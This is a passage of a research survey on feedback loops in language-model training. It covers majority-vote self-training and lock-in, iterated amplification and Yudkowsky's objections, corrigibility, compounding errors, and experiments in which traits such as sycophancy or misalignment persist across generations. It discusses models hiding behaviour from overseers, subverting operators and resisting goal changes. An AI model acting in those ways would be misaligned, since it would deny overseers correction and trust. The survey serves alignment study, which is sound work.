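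where B is the accumulated side effect on the gap and σ includes the extra noise. In one of the paper's three-answer examples, the disadvantaged answer needs to start at about 41.7% against 38.3% just to have an even chance. If the two start level and η = 0.01, it wins only about 4% of the time. Smaller steps reduce the noise but not B, so this bias becomes more decisive as training slows down.

The researchers tested their account on two Qwen models and one Llama model, using 500 ten-option questions per model. Before training, they measured how updating each answer letter's score would change the other letters' scores, simulated each training run 2,000 times, and saved the forecasts. They evaluated the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better. In five new settings for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the simulation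 scored 0.149, compared with 0.224 for a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes using only the initial answer probabilities.

The forecasts ranked the questions well, but their probabilities were too extreme for the two smaller models and too cautious for the larger one. The formula without B, which the researchers had also committed to in advance, failed badly and could match the outcomes only if they set the step to 12 to 40 times its real size. The formula with B closely matched the simulation, but the researchers calculated its predictions after training.

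They also trained questions together. In sets of two, a question's own updates supplied 80% of the push on the gap between its leading answers, but in sets of 64 they supplied only 8%. The initial leader won 68% of the time in sets of 64, close to the simulation's prediction of 67%, compared with 83% when the same questions were trained alone. Sharing parameters made the winner harder to predict from a question's initial answers, but it did not stop the question from settling on one answer. When training on sets of 64 continued for 300 steps, the leading answer was never later overtaken in any of the 1,792 questions that had reached the 95% threshold. That total includes repeated questions because it comes from 14 sets, each trained with two optimisers.

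All these answers were single letters, and training included no penalty or bonus to preserve variety. The law doesn't yet cover long solutions, where many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer.

### Correct answers that disappear

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual maths problems through majority-vote training with full written solutions. They trained three models on sets of 30 to 500 problems, going through each set 30 or 60 times.

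MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems. On the problems that Llama-3.2-3B eventually got wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none in the final third of training. The correct answer made up 41% of the samples while the winning answer was still changing often, and 3% after the votes settled. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the correct answer is still a viable minority, the extinction window.

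In the reported runs, 21.6% of problems degraded and only 0.7% were newly learned. These figures depend heavily on the definitions. A degraded problem starts with at least 50% of the model's responses correct and loses more than 20 percentage points. A learned problem starts below 15% and ends at 50% or more. A problem that rises from 20% to 100% therefore counts as showing no significant change, not as learned. Such gains, and gains on problems the model already mostly solved, can raise average accuracy without adding to the learned total.

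Even so, some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, 53.8% of problems degraded, by an average of 63 points. That should have lowered average accuracy by about 34 points, and gains in the other categories could have offset almost none of the loss. Yet the reported accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Lin and colleagues argue that the average hides the damage, but a loss that large would show up in an average over the same problems. The accuracy figure may come from an earlier point in training, or the two measures may differ in some other way. The evidence that correct answers disappear over time is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact share of problems harmed.

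The damage also varied greatly between models. Qwen3-4B, which already solved most MATH-500 problems reliably, got worse on only 0.8% of the benchmark. Llama-3.2-3B solved almost nothing on AIME 2025, so its accuracy there could not fall much. Losses were largest between these extremes, where a model often found the right answer but also had a plausible wrong one.

Lin and colleagues propose a warning signal that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They track the flip rate, which is the share of problems whose winning answer changes from one step to the next. It usually rises early and then drops as the votes settle, before accuracy visibly falls. But it also drops when a model settles on correct answers, so it can show that the answers are settling but not whether they are correct.

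The TTRL-Guard method uses the flip rate in three ways. While a problem's winning answer keeps changing, it reduces the reward for matching the vote and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the samples. Once a contested problem has settled, it skips most further updates on it. On MATH-500, the method cut the share of problems on which Llama-3.2-3B lost any accuracy from 60.2% to 28.0%. Average accuracy across four tests rose from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B.

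The method mostly protected what the models could already do. On MATH-500, the share of problems that Llama-3.2-3B newly learned rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. The thresholds may also need adjusting for each dataset.

### Preventing lock-in and reversing it

Rewarding minority answers is a form of exploration, the researchers' term for anything in training that keeps a model from settling on one answer. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculated how strong such a reward must be to prevent collapse. They define collapse as one answer to a question taking nearly all the probability, which is lock-in when that answer is wrong.

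Their bonus for an answer is c log(G/N), where G is the number of samples, N is how many of them gave that answer, and c sets the strength. Near lock-in, a typical group with any disagreement has G − 1 copies of the leading answer and one rival. The leading answer earns 1 + c log(G/(G − 1)), and the rival earns c log G. The rival earns more when

c > 1/log(G − 1),

which is 0.24 for groups of 64.

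GRPO usually also divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If developers add the bonus before this division, it scales the vote reward and the bonus together, so the threshold for preventing or undoing collapse stays at 0.24. If they add the bonus afterwards, the division enlarges only the vote reward. When 63 samples agree and one dissents, the standard deviation is 0.124, so the vote counts about eight times as much and undoing collapse requires c = 1.95. While the votes are still split, the standard deviation is larger, so preventing collapse requires only c = 0.78 with ten possible answers, or 0.57 with free-form answers.

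The gap between the bonus needed to prevent collapse and the larger bonus needed to reverse it depends on group size and on where the bonus is added. With groups of eight, preventing collapse takes a bonus of about 1.4, and reversing it takes about 1.55. In multiple-choice tests with groups of 16 and 64, a bonus added after the division kept an untrained model from collapsing, but a collapsed model recovered only when the bonus exceeded the higher threshold.

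A different kind of exploration, which pulls the model towards giving every answer equal probability, can also be weaker if it starts early. Hwang and Hwang analyse a reward for agreeing with another sample. With ten possible answers, the pull needs a strength of 0.18 to prevent collapse if the leading answer has 20% of the probability and the others share the rest equally, and 0.28 once the leading answer has half.

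Hwang and Hwang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 maths problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems they counted had collapsed onto one answer. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division cut this to at most 2%, but adding it after the division had almost no effect. None of these free-form runs started from a collapsed model, so the evidence for a gap between preventing collapse and releasing a model from it comes from the theory and the multiple-choice tests.

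Keeping more answers available made a single sample less likely to be correct. With the bonus before the division, at least one of 32 samples was correct on 71% of problems, compared with 56% without it. But a single sample was correct 36.5% of the time, compared with 48.1% without it. Even when a separate model chose the best of 32 solutions, the trained model with the bonus scored 56.9%, below the untrained model's 60.3%.

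Exploration that treats all answers alike also can't correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that such exploration never changes the order of the answers' probabilities when one question is trained separately with average updates. It can bring a lost answer back into the samples, but something else, such as an outside checker, has to favour that answer because it is correct.

### Primacy bias and resets

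Early training can have lasting effects even when rewards come from the environment. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes systems that fit their first experiences so closely that they learn poorly from later, more useful ones. The remedy is to periodically reset part or all of the network to random parameters during training while keeping the stored experience.

Resets improved results across many tasks and network designs, including cases where penalising large weights or using dropout was not enough. On a simulated running task where the bias didn't seem to be a problem, performance dropped after each reset but recovered within a few thousand steps.

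*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* later questioned this explanation. It traces much of the failure to diverging value estimates and reports that normalising the network's features allowed learning to continue without resets. A system with this problem may therefore need more stable value estimates rather than a reset.

Resets work because the stored experience contains rewards that the network did not produce. Majority-vote training has no such rewards. Restoring the original model would bring back the lost answers, but also the original votes. If the race law applies, a correct answer with a 15% chance of winning the first time would have about a 15% chance the next time. A reset would help more if the developer also added an outside check or changed the training data.

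### When wrong votes cancel and when they stick

Wilson and colleagues found that wrong votes had little effect on the direction of a large batch's update. Their experiment differed from the others in how often the model saw each question.

| | Wilson and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | *The Race Is Decided Early!*, largest sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the dataset | 29,000 | 30 to 500 | 64 |
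| Times each question appeared | At most once | 30 or 60 | Up to 300 |
| Questions per batch | 256 | 8 | 64 |

In the first batch that Wilson and colleagues examined, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions with usable comparisons. The combined update still favoured the correct answer on 82% of them. A question that appears once receives only one small push in the wrong direction, but these pushes can add up across 60 appearances if the same wrong answer keeps winning.

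Batch size probably matters as well. Lin and colleagues used eight questions per batch, well below the few dozen that seem to be needed for errors to cancel, and their settings appear to split each batch into single-question updates. Errors then have little chance to cancel within an update, although they could still partly cancel across updates.

The greatest risk seems to come from repeating questions on which a correct answer and a popular wrong one start out almost equally common. Difficulty alone does not explain the results. In Wilson and colleagues' comparison run, which trained on correct answers, the majority was right on only 32% to 40% of questions at the reported steps, yet errors still cancelled. Repetition alone is not enough either, since Qwen3-4B went through MATH-500 30 times with very little degradation.

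The type of answer may matter too. Better reasoning on one maths problem can help with another, so updates from many problems can together push a model towards correct answers. A preference for the letter B on one multiple-choice question doesn't help the model answer others correctly. In Hwang and Hwang's multiple-choice tests, questions trained together mostly settled on the same letter, so their errors reinforced each other.

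A model can also improve overall while its errors on the training questions become permanent, as happened in He and colleagues' 32-problem experiment. None of the three experiments in the table varied repetition while keeping the model, batch size and number of updates the same, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to repetition.

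## The argument that amplification and distillation preserve values

The researchers in the lock-in experiments knew the correct answers even when they kept them out of training. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed iterated amplification for tasks such as setting economic policy or designing a city's transit system, where nobody knows the correct answer and no one person can judge every part of a proposal. Christiano, who developed the idea, also hoped it would keep a system's values acceptable as its abilities grew far beyond those of the person training it.

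### A person and many copies

A person, H, breaks a hard question into easier ones. Copies of the current model, X, answer these, and H combines their answers. X then trains to predict the combined answer directly from the original question, and copies of the improved X help H in the next generation. At first X answers at random, so it can learn only what H can answer alone. Once X has learned to answer those simple questions, H can use its answers to tackle slightly harder ones.

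To compare two transit designs, for example, the human H might ask some copies of X about costs and others about risks or about which passengers each design would serve badly. Combining the answers requires value judgments, such as which risks are worth accepting. Nobody writes these judgments down as a goal for X, but Christiano and colleagues hope X will learn them, along with the rest of the task, from the answers that H and the copies produce together.

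Each generation needs only a small gain. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, X can still learn from them, and over many generations the effect could be very large. Suppose H always consults two copies and X imitates the team perfectly. X then does the work of one person after the first generation, three after the second and 2^n − 1 after n generations, which is more than a million after 20.

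In *Capability amplification*, Christiano (2019) considers the limit of this process. If imitation is perfect, each copy of X can be replaced with the team it imitates, and the same can be done within that team, until only copies of H remain. Under some simple assumptions, the sequence approaches a fixed point that depends only on H and on how the copies work together. The final system's values would then come from a person, though one working as part of an enormous organisation.

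### The inductive argument

An argument by induction shows that the first item in a series has some property and that each item passes it on to the next. Here the property is having acceptable values, and the argument needs four premises:

1. The first system has acceptable values.
2. If a model has acceptable values, so does the team of H and its copies.
3. If the team has acceptable values, so does the model that learns to imitate it.
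4. Small errors do not build up over the generations.

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018) lists the second and third conditions among those that seem necessary but are probably not sufficient. If amplification and distillation both preserved values exactly, the fourth condition would be redundant. But if "acceptable" allows some error, a system just within the limit can train a successor just outside it.

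The argument is appealing because nobody would have to judge a system far more capable than themselves. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu (2018) describes each new model as stronger than the last one but weaker than the team that trains it, so the team should be able to spot its mistakes. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* points out that the team in every generation also includes a human.

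### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five algorithmic tasks:

- apply a rearrangement of 64 items up to 63 times and say where one item ends up;
- work out a variable's value from 64 definitions, many of which refer to other variables;
- add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern;
- find the distance between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links;
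- find the label of the group to which a point belongs.

A hand-written program replaced the human. To find an item's position after 32 rearrangements, it queried X for the position after 16, then queried X again for the position after 16 more, starting from there. A second network learned to predict the program's subquestions and final answers, and this predictor helped produce most of the training data for X.

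Iterated amplification was at most modestly slower to learn the tasks than training a network on the correct answers, but it needed about twice as much computation per question. The network trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples, whereas iterated amplification consulted the program 6,000 to 24,000 times per task.

The copies of X in the team used a moving average of its parameters over about 1,000 batches rather than its latest parameters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a target network. Early experiments suggested that the averaging made training more stable.

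Training used no reward and no answer key, but it had an outside signal. The program could look up basic facts, such as where one rearrangement sends an item or whether two points are linked, and the results were always correct.

For a rough estimate of how much this helps, suppose imitation adds an error rate of 0.1% at every level of difficulty. Applying a rearrangement two or three times requires only basic facts, so X is wrong 0.1% of the time. Applying it four to seven times requires two of those answers, which raises the error rate to about 0.3%. Three levels later, at 32 to 63 times, the rate is about 3.1%. The error more than doubles at each level, but there are only five levels and the lowest rests on correct facts, so more generations of training don't increase the error.

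The network task was more like bootstrapping. To find the first step of a route, the program took a suggestion from X, compared it with another suggestion or a random neighbour, and kept the one X rated as closer to the destination. It then estimated the whole distance as one plus X's estimate for the rest of the route, which has the same form as a bootstrapped value estimate. But the answers came from a fixed list of symbols, so no estimate could grow without limit.

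Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show whether people can break down real tasks. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei called it preliminary and expected later versions to include feedback from actual people. Every question also had a correct answer that involved no value judgment. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of loop can learn without a reward, but it did not test whether the loop preserves values.

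### Whether amplification keeps values

A weak system may seem to have acceptable values only because it can't do much harm. If an assistant can't invent a convincing lie, its honesty is a poor guide to what it would do once it could. Good behaviour in the first generation is therefore weak evidence that a much more capable generation would behave well.

The method of amplification matters too. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, presents AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept, but concedes that using its tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. An aligned system, in this sense, tries to do what its operators want. A strong search finds whatever scores best, including plans that score well only because the score is a poor measure of what people want. This problem doesn't arise in Go, where winning is the whole goal, but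 a search that maximised bus passengers' reported satisfaction might manipulate the survey instead of improving the buses. Christiano hopes that letting an aligned system think for longer would avoid this problem.

Well-meaning assistants can still produce a bad result together. In an example from Zhu, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants proposes increasing the number of views, and another does so by counting every view three times. The second group doesn't know what the view count is for. Zhu describes preserving alignment during amplification as an open question.

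Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), pressed this objection in a written exchange with Christiano in 2018. If a thousand people each carry out one step of a calculation that none of them understands, their good intentions do not affect what it is used for. Yudkowsky asked how assistants that know only arithmetic, and have one day to learn more, could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. He suspected they could do this only by mechanically running a more intelligent program that none of them understood.

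Christiano replied that misalignment comes from specific pressures to optimise for the wrong thing, not simply from combining parts. His plan is to start with weak systems that lack such pressures and combine them without adding any. He agreed that the plan fails if the assistants end up running a harmful optimiser, and proposed testing the disagreement on concrete tasks. *Capability amplification* contains a similar puzzle, in which people who have never encountered calculus must write a good textbook on general relativity, each working for only one day. The understanding would have to be spread across many people, which Christiano says sounds like a hard problem.

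Yudkowsky also questioned where the improvement would stop. Suppose a network plays better Go the longer it runs, up to some limit. A second network trained to copy the longer runs would not exceed that limit unless something outside the loop indicated which moves were better. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually. The argument therefore depends on H's considered judgment as well as H's present values.

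### Whether distillation keeps values

A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* calls safe distillation the hardest part of the approach. Training compares X's answers with the team's on particular questions, but it doesn't directly compare their reasons or their answers to questions that never come up.

Yudkowsky's example is a program that solves Rubik's cubes. Anyone can check that it solves them, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending radio signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would add no hidden behavior, but an imitation that people can't tell apart from that person could have any flaw they can't detect.

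Christiano agreed that exact imitation is unrealistic and proposed two other protections. The overseer would be stronger than the model and able to inspect its internal computation, and developers would search for inputs that make the model behave badly. He said that if either protection turned out to be impossible, he would largely accept that the approach was doomed. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he was optimistic about verification, interpretability and adversarial training, while MIRI was pessimistic.

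Zhu considers the worry that imitation might lose subtle features of a person's values over 100 rounds. Zhu replies that imitation would mostly give each new model a starting point, while reinforcement learning would be the main method for keeping it aligned. The stronger team would occasionally examine the model's reasoning in detail and severely penalise any attempt to subvert its operators.

The penalty, however large, deters only violations that an examination can reveal. Suppose the team examines 1% of actions and an undetected violation earns the model one point. If examinations always catch the violation, it loses the model points on average when the penalty exceeds 99 points. If they catch it only half the time, the penalty must exceed 199 points.

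People can't examine everything themselves, either. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) estimates that a powerful AI might need to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, so a learned imitation of the overseer would have to do most of the evaluation. That imitation might depart from the real person's judgment or not understand a plan for unfamiliar technology. The 2018 experiment also used a learned imitation, although its developers kept training it on new decisions by the program it imitated.

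The essay rejects iterated amplification as unlikely to work well, but defends the related idea of a system that acts as its overseer would currently approve. It compares this to a person who admires an honest friend and rejects a plan to deceive that friend because the friend they imagine now disapproves of it, even though the deception would win the friend's approval. A commenter notes that nothing in this arrangement corrects the imagined approval if it departs from what is good.

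### Corrigibility as self-correction

Christiano's main reply to the problem of accumulated error is that a system can help correct itself. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) calls a system corrigible if it helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

Most systems would prefer successors that share their own preferences, so an error in those preferences would persist or grow. A corrigible system would instead prefer successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it misunderstands some of them, it knows that the overseer would want the misunderstanding fixed. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, in which systems that start close enough to acceptable behaviour tend to move closer to it. On this view, developers don't have to get a system's values exactly right at the start.

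Zhu applies this to a chain of assistants, each delegating to the next. The original instructions may be badly distorted by the hundredth assistant, and Zhu accepts that ordinary alignment could be distorted in the same way. The assistants therefore need to pass on alignment together with extreme caution about whether they are aligned. A cautious assistant asks when it is unsure, so the instructions don't have to be passed down 100 times without a check.

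Corrigibility could itself become distorted. Christiano's intuition is that it is simple enough to learn and that somewhat corrigible systems will act to become more corrigible. Zhu reports that Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the whole approach if this intuition were wrong. *Corrigibility* also concedes that some small changes to a system could take it out of the basin, and that learned corrigibility doesn't protect against failures in learning.

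The system's reason for being corrigible also matters. If it accepts correction only because doing so serves its long-term goals, a slight difference between those goals and the overseer's could make them adversaries. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) observes that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further changes to its goals. It proposes a way to modify nearly any goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts such changes without losing performance. If that works, corrigibility may be achievable, but developers would have to build it in deliberately.

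In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano invited arguments that the approach was doomed and acknowledged that it had many possible problems and missing pieces.

### How errors add up

A simple equation shows what the argument needs from each generation. Let e(k) be the error in a system's values after k generations, on a scale where 0 means no error and 1 means complete failure. Then suppose that

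e(k+1) = r e(k) + d,

where r is the share of existing error that the next generation inherits and d is the new error it adds. If r is below 1, each generation corrects some of the old error. If r is above 1, it magnifies it. The table starts from e(0) = 0, with d = 0.01.

| r | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 26 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.041 | 0.065 | 0.094 | Settles at 0.1 |
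| 0.99 | 0.049 | 0.096 | 0.230 | Settles at 1 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.260 | Grows by 0.01 a round |
| 1.1 | 0.061 | 0.159 | 1.092 | Passes 1 in round 26 |

When r is below 1, the error settles at d/(1 − r). Self-correction therefore keeps the error small only if it is strong compared with the new errors. With r = 0.99, the process fails completely in the long run, even though every generation corrects some of the error.

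These cases would be hard to tell apart in an experiment with five generations, since the totals range only from 0.041 to 0.061. A more informative test would deliberately introduce a large error into a model and measure whether the error grows or shrinks in the next generation.

Christiano's basin of attraction amounts to the claim that r is below 1 for systems that start close enough to acceptable values. Results about value estimates, votes or games cannot give a number for r when a system copies values, but they do suggest what could increase r or d.

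### Divergence and the whole generation

In temporal-difference learning, the Bellman backup always reduces the largest possible error, but the fit that follows can more than undo the improvement. The same could happen with values. If the team removes 20% of the inherited error and distillation then magnifies the rest by 30%, r is 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, so the error grows even though amplification improves the system's values every time. Checking each step by its own measure is therefore not enough, and developers need to measure the same error before and after a full generation.

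The choice of training questions could also affect r. Value estimates diverged when the data underweighted the states that supplied the targets. Likewise, a team that trains X mostly on everyday requests might have little control over its behaviour in rare emergencies, even if later generations rely on X's judgment there.

The comparison has limits because a value estimate is a number that can double, while an aim such as honesty has no obvious size. The divergence proofs depend on how estimates share parameters, so applying them to aims would require a similar account of how one aim affects another. Measured rewards also determine which value estimates are correct, whereas a loop that copied aims could be stable and still converge to bad ones if H's judgment led there.

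### Delay and the time to notice

A target network slowed the growth in the two-state example but didn't stop it. If r is 1.1, spending twice as long on each generation doubles the time before the error passes 1, but the error still passes 1 in round 26. The delay is useful if people use it to find and correct the error. Training each generation for longer could also reduce r if incomplete training was causing the problem, much as longer fits stabilised Baird's counterexample.

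A moving average, like the one in the 2018 experiment, can smooth out random changes and so reduce d, but it doesn't remove an error that goes in the same direction in every batch.

Keeping the original teacher permanently would prevent inherited errors from compounding, because every new model would learn from the same source. In language-model experiments, frozen teachers were usually stable but sometimes limited how much students improved. A developer might prefer to freeze a system's values while its skills improve. A target network can't do this, because it delays updates to all the parameters together and the same answers convey both skills and values.

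### What an outside score can correct

In the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable. Iterated amplification has no game results to correct it and relies on H instead.

H can correct only the errors that someone notices. Suppose each generation adds 0.005 of visible error and 0.005 of hidden error, and oversight removes a tenth of the visible error each time. After 50 generations, the visible error has levelled off at about 0.05, while the hidden error has reached 0.25 and is still growing. The overseer's measurements would look stable because they cover only the visible error. Superhuman Go programs trained by self-play had a similar hidden error in how they judged rings of stones.

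Human judgment is less reliable than the rules of Go because people can be mistaken, inconsistent or open to flattery. But people can also act on a suspicion. KataGo's developers, for example, added ring positions to its training once they knew about the weakness. An overseer could expose some hidden errors by checking neglected situations, but only after thinking of where to look. Even a correct score doesn't guarantee that r is below 1, since a model trained with an accurate program grader still collapsed.

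### Errors that point the same way

The equation treats error as a single number, but errors in different directions can partly cancel, as many wrong votes did within a large batch. If new errors were unrelated from one generation to the next, the total would usually be smaller than the table shows.

Errors in values may often be similar across topics. If H consistently prefers agreeable answers, that preference affects advice about health, money and politics. Training on more topics then strengthens the bias instead of averaging it out.

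Shared errors also weaken one of the proposed protections. Zhu describes reliability amplification, which combines several systems that are usually right into a group that is right more often. If a question needs ten subanswers, and each has a 1% chance of a failure that ruins the final answer, the final answer fails about 10% of the time. Replacing each subanswer with a majority vote among three independent copies would cut this to about 0.3%. But the vote changes nothing if the copies always make the same mistakes, and copies of one model are likely to share many mistakes.

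The cancellation results came from maths, and it is unclear whether updates towards good values also share a direction. On contested moral questions, people may not agree on which answer is correct.

### Lock-in and the edge of the basin

In majority-vote training, a correct answer can't win once it has disappeared from the samples. Self-correction has a similar weakness because it depends on the system continuing to raise doubts. If a model learns never to question some assumption, it won't bring that assumption to its overseer, and later generations will have no examples of anyone questioning it.

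This means r may change as the error grows. Suppose r is 0.9 while the error is at most 0.3, but 1.1 above that level because the system no longer seeks correction. With d = 0.01, the error normally settles at 0.1. If one bad generation then adds 0.25, the error jumps to 0.35, rises to 0.395 in the next generation and keeps growing. Christiano likewise says that a corrigible team will manage its drift unless the drift is large enough to disrupt corrigibility.

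The comparison with voting is too pessimistic in one respect, because a person can write new examples that restore a missing doubt and a vote cannot. The comparison also implies that lock-in is a failure, although a system locked into good values would be harder to corrupt. Before lock-in, developers would have to know that the values were good.

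## Experiments on traits and values over successive generations

Christiano's argument holds only if errors in a system's values shrink, or at least do not grow, from one generation to the next. Researchers can test this by giving a model an unwanted trait, retraining on its outputs and measuring the trait again. A group at the University of Chicago did this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, published in May 2026. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.

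### Seven implanted traits

The traits were mystical bliss, superstitious optimism about luck, sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, pessimism about the chipmaker Nvidia's shares, and misalignment. One misaligned answer advised a user to put an entire bonus into a single tech start-up. The basic procedure was:

1. Fine-tune an original model on a small set of examples that show the trait. The result is the seed model.
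2. Have the latest model answer open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas.
3. Train a fresh copy of the original model on those answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Every cycle started from the original model, so the trait could be passed on only through the text. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the answers from 1 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. A run counted as showing amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the trait score was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

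In most runs the trait persisted or faded. With enough seed examples, bliss lasted for 20 cycles in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model without growing. Luck grew when the researchers used 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. They then repeated some of the runs that had shown growth, keeping the seed model and changing only the random numbers. The growth recurred in none of the ten repeats for luck and in five of the ten for sycophancy. When they also retrained the seed model, it did not recur in any repeat.

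A second set of experiments simulated what happens when model-written text enters the web data used to train later models. The models wrote free-form documents instead of chat answers, and the researchers tested three traits on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* reports amplification in 12 of 270 trials, or about 4%. In the clearest examples, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per cycle but not with 50. Growth was somewhat easier to reproduce with documents than with chat answers.

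The threshold detects large jumps better than slow drift. A trait that started at 60 and grew by 1% per cycle would reach only 73 after 20 cycles and wouldn't count. A trait that started above 85 could never count. The rule also uses the highest score from the fourth cycle onwards, so a noisy run can qualify more easily. The count of 12 cases may therefore overstate how often traits jumped, and it is a poor measure of slow changes.

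### Always preferring the newest model

The results were very different under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers labelled the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, without anyone judging them, to imitate users who always like the newest version best. They also kept training the same model from cycle to cycle.

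| Training data | Starting point of each cycle | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | Original model | Trait persists or fades |
| Documents | Original model | Trait persists or fades; growth in 12 of 270 trials |
| Preference pairs | Original model | Trait persists or fades |
| Preference pairs | Previous cycle's model | Trait often grows, sometimes to an extreme |

Luck and bliss grew across a wide range of settings when training continued from the previous model. Restarting from the original model nearly eliminated the growth. The only exception combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, where the score still stopped rising after the second cycle.

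The starting point of each cycle matters because the effects of training can compound. If one cycle doubles the odds of a superstitious answer, five cycles on the same model multiply the odds by 32, while a model that restarts each time gets only one doubling. DPO includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, but here the reference was the model at the start of each cycle, so the penalty slowed each step without limiting the total change, as in majority-vote training with a moving reference.

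Answers usually became less coherent as the trait grew. In one run on chat answers, the luck score approached its maximum, but the answers were mostly repeated emojis. The researchers call this a natural deterrent, since a developer would be unlikely to release such a model. The deterrent is weaker under continual DPO, where the trait grows most reliably. Sentences there became much shorter by the fourth cycle, but coherence scores stayed fairly high, and the answers at first became more varied as the trait grew.

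The researchers consider sycophancy a likely candidate for this kind of growth, because users may consistently prefer agreeable answers. Their DPO experiments tested luck, bliss, misalignment and misanthropy, but not sycophancy. They also used only 12 test questions per trait, small datasets and two model families.

### Political bias in GPT-2

An earlier experiment found that political bias grew without any preference training. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 1,518 US news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The trained model generated a new version of each article from its title and successive passages, and the next model was trained on these versions. They continued this for ten generations and used a separate classifier to label the political leaning of every article.

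Before this training, the classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning and 47.9% as centrist. Training on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. It then rose to 67.6% in the sixth generation and levelled off. In one example, the original article referred to undocumented immigrants, while every later version called them illegal immigrants.

The text also became largely incoherent by the tenth generation. The classifier was trained on human journalism, so its labels for this text are less reliable. But perplexity kept improving, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

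Keeping 10% of the real articles in each round prevented the collapse and brought the right-leaning share down to 41.9% by the tenth generation. In a second experiment, which used only centrist articles, the same remedy kept the text coherent, but the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that bias can grow without collapse. But a model that copied this dataset perfectly would produce 100% centrist articles, so at least some of the rise could come from the model learning its data better.

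They also looked for neurons whose weights changed along with the bias or the text quality. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 tracked bias, 1,033 tracked quality and 389 tracked both. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 364, so the result fits their view that bias and collapse have separate causes, though the evidence is only correlational.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference is probably where the trait came from. The Chicago group implanted traits that the original model mostly lacked, then returned to that model in every cycle. GPT-2's tilt existed before the experiment began. Griffiths and Kalish showed that a chain of learners gradually replaces what it was taught with what the learners already favoured. An implanted trait should then fade, while a tendency the model already has should return or grow, which is roughly what the two groups found. If this explanation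 is right, the Chicago results are less reassuring about tendencies that models have before the loop starts.

How the models generated text probably matters too, as it did in the model-collapse experiments. GPT-2 always output its most likely next token, while the Chicago models sampled their answers.

Some of GPT-2's shift may not come from self-generated text, since one round of training on balanced human articles had already moved it seven points to the right. Separating the two effects requires a control model trained repeatedly on human text alone. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a study of social bias in synthetic biographies, includes such a control.

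### Traits in unrelated data

A 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggests that deleting every text that shows a trait may not stop one model from passing it to another. As Nief, Fu and colleagues recount in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the experimenters told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers and trained a student model on the rest. After training, the student was more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

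The teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which numbers it writes. Training the student to reproduce those choices can move shared parameters in a direction that also favours cats. In a later experiment, the effect disappeared when researchers did not train the student on the tokens where it and the teacher would have made different predictions.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depended on LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model's weights instead of the weights themselves, and on the add-on's size, called its rank. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After rank-32 training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) as in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt.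 The effect did not appear at rank 2 or when they trained all of the model's weights.

This makes accidental transmission over many generations less likely but doesn't rule it out. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service trains them. These experiments show that a trait can pass unseen from teacher to student, but they cover only one such step, so they don't show whether the trait grows over successive generations.

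### A habit that grew across released models

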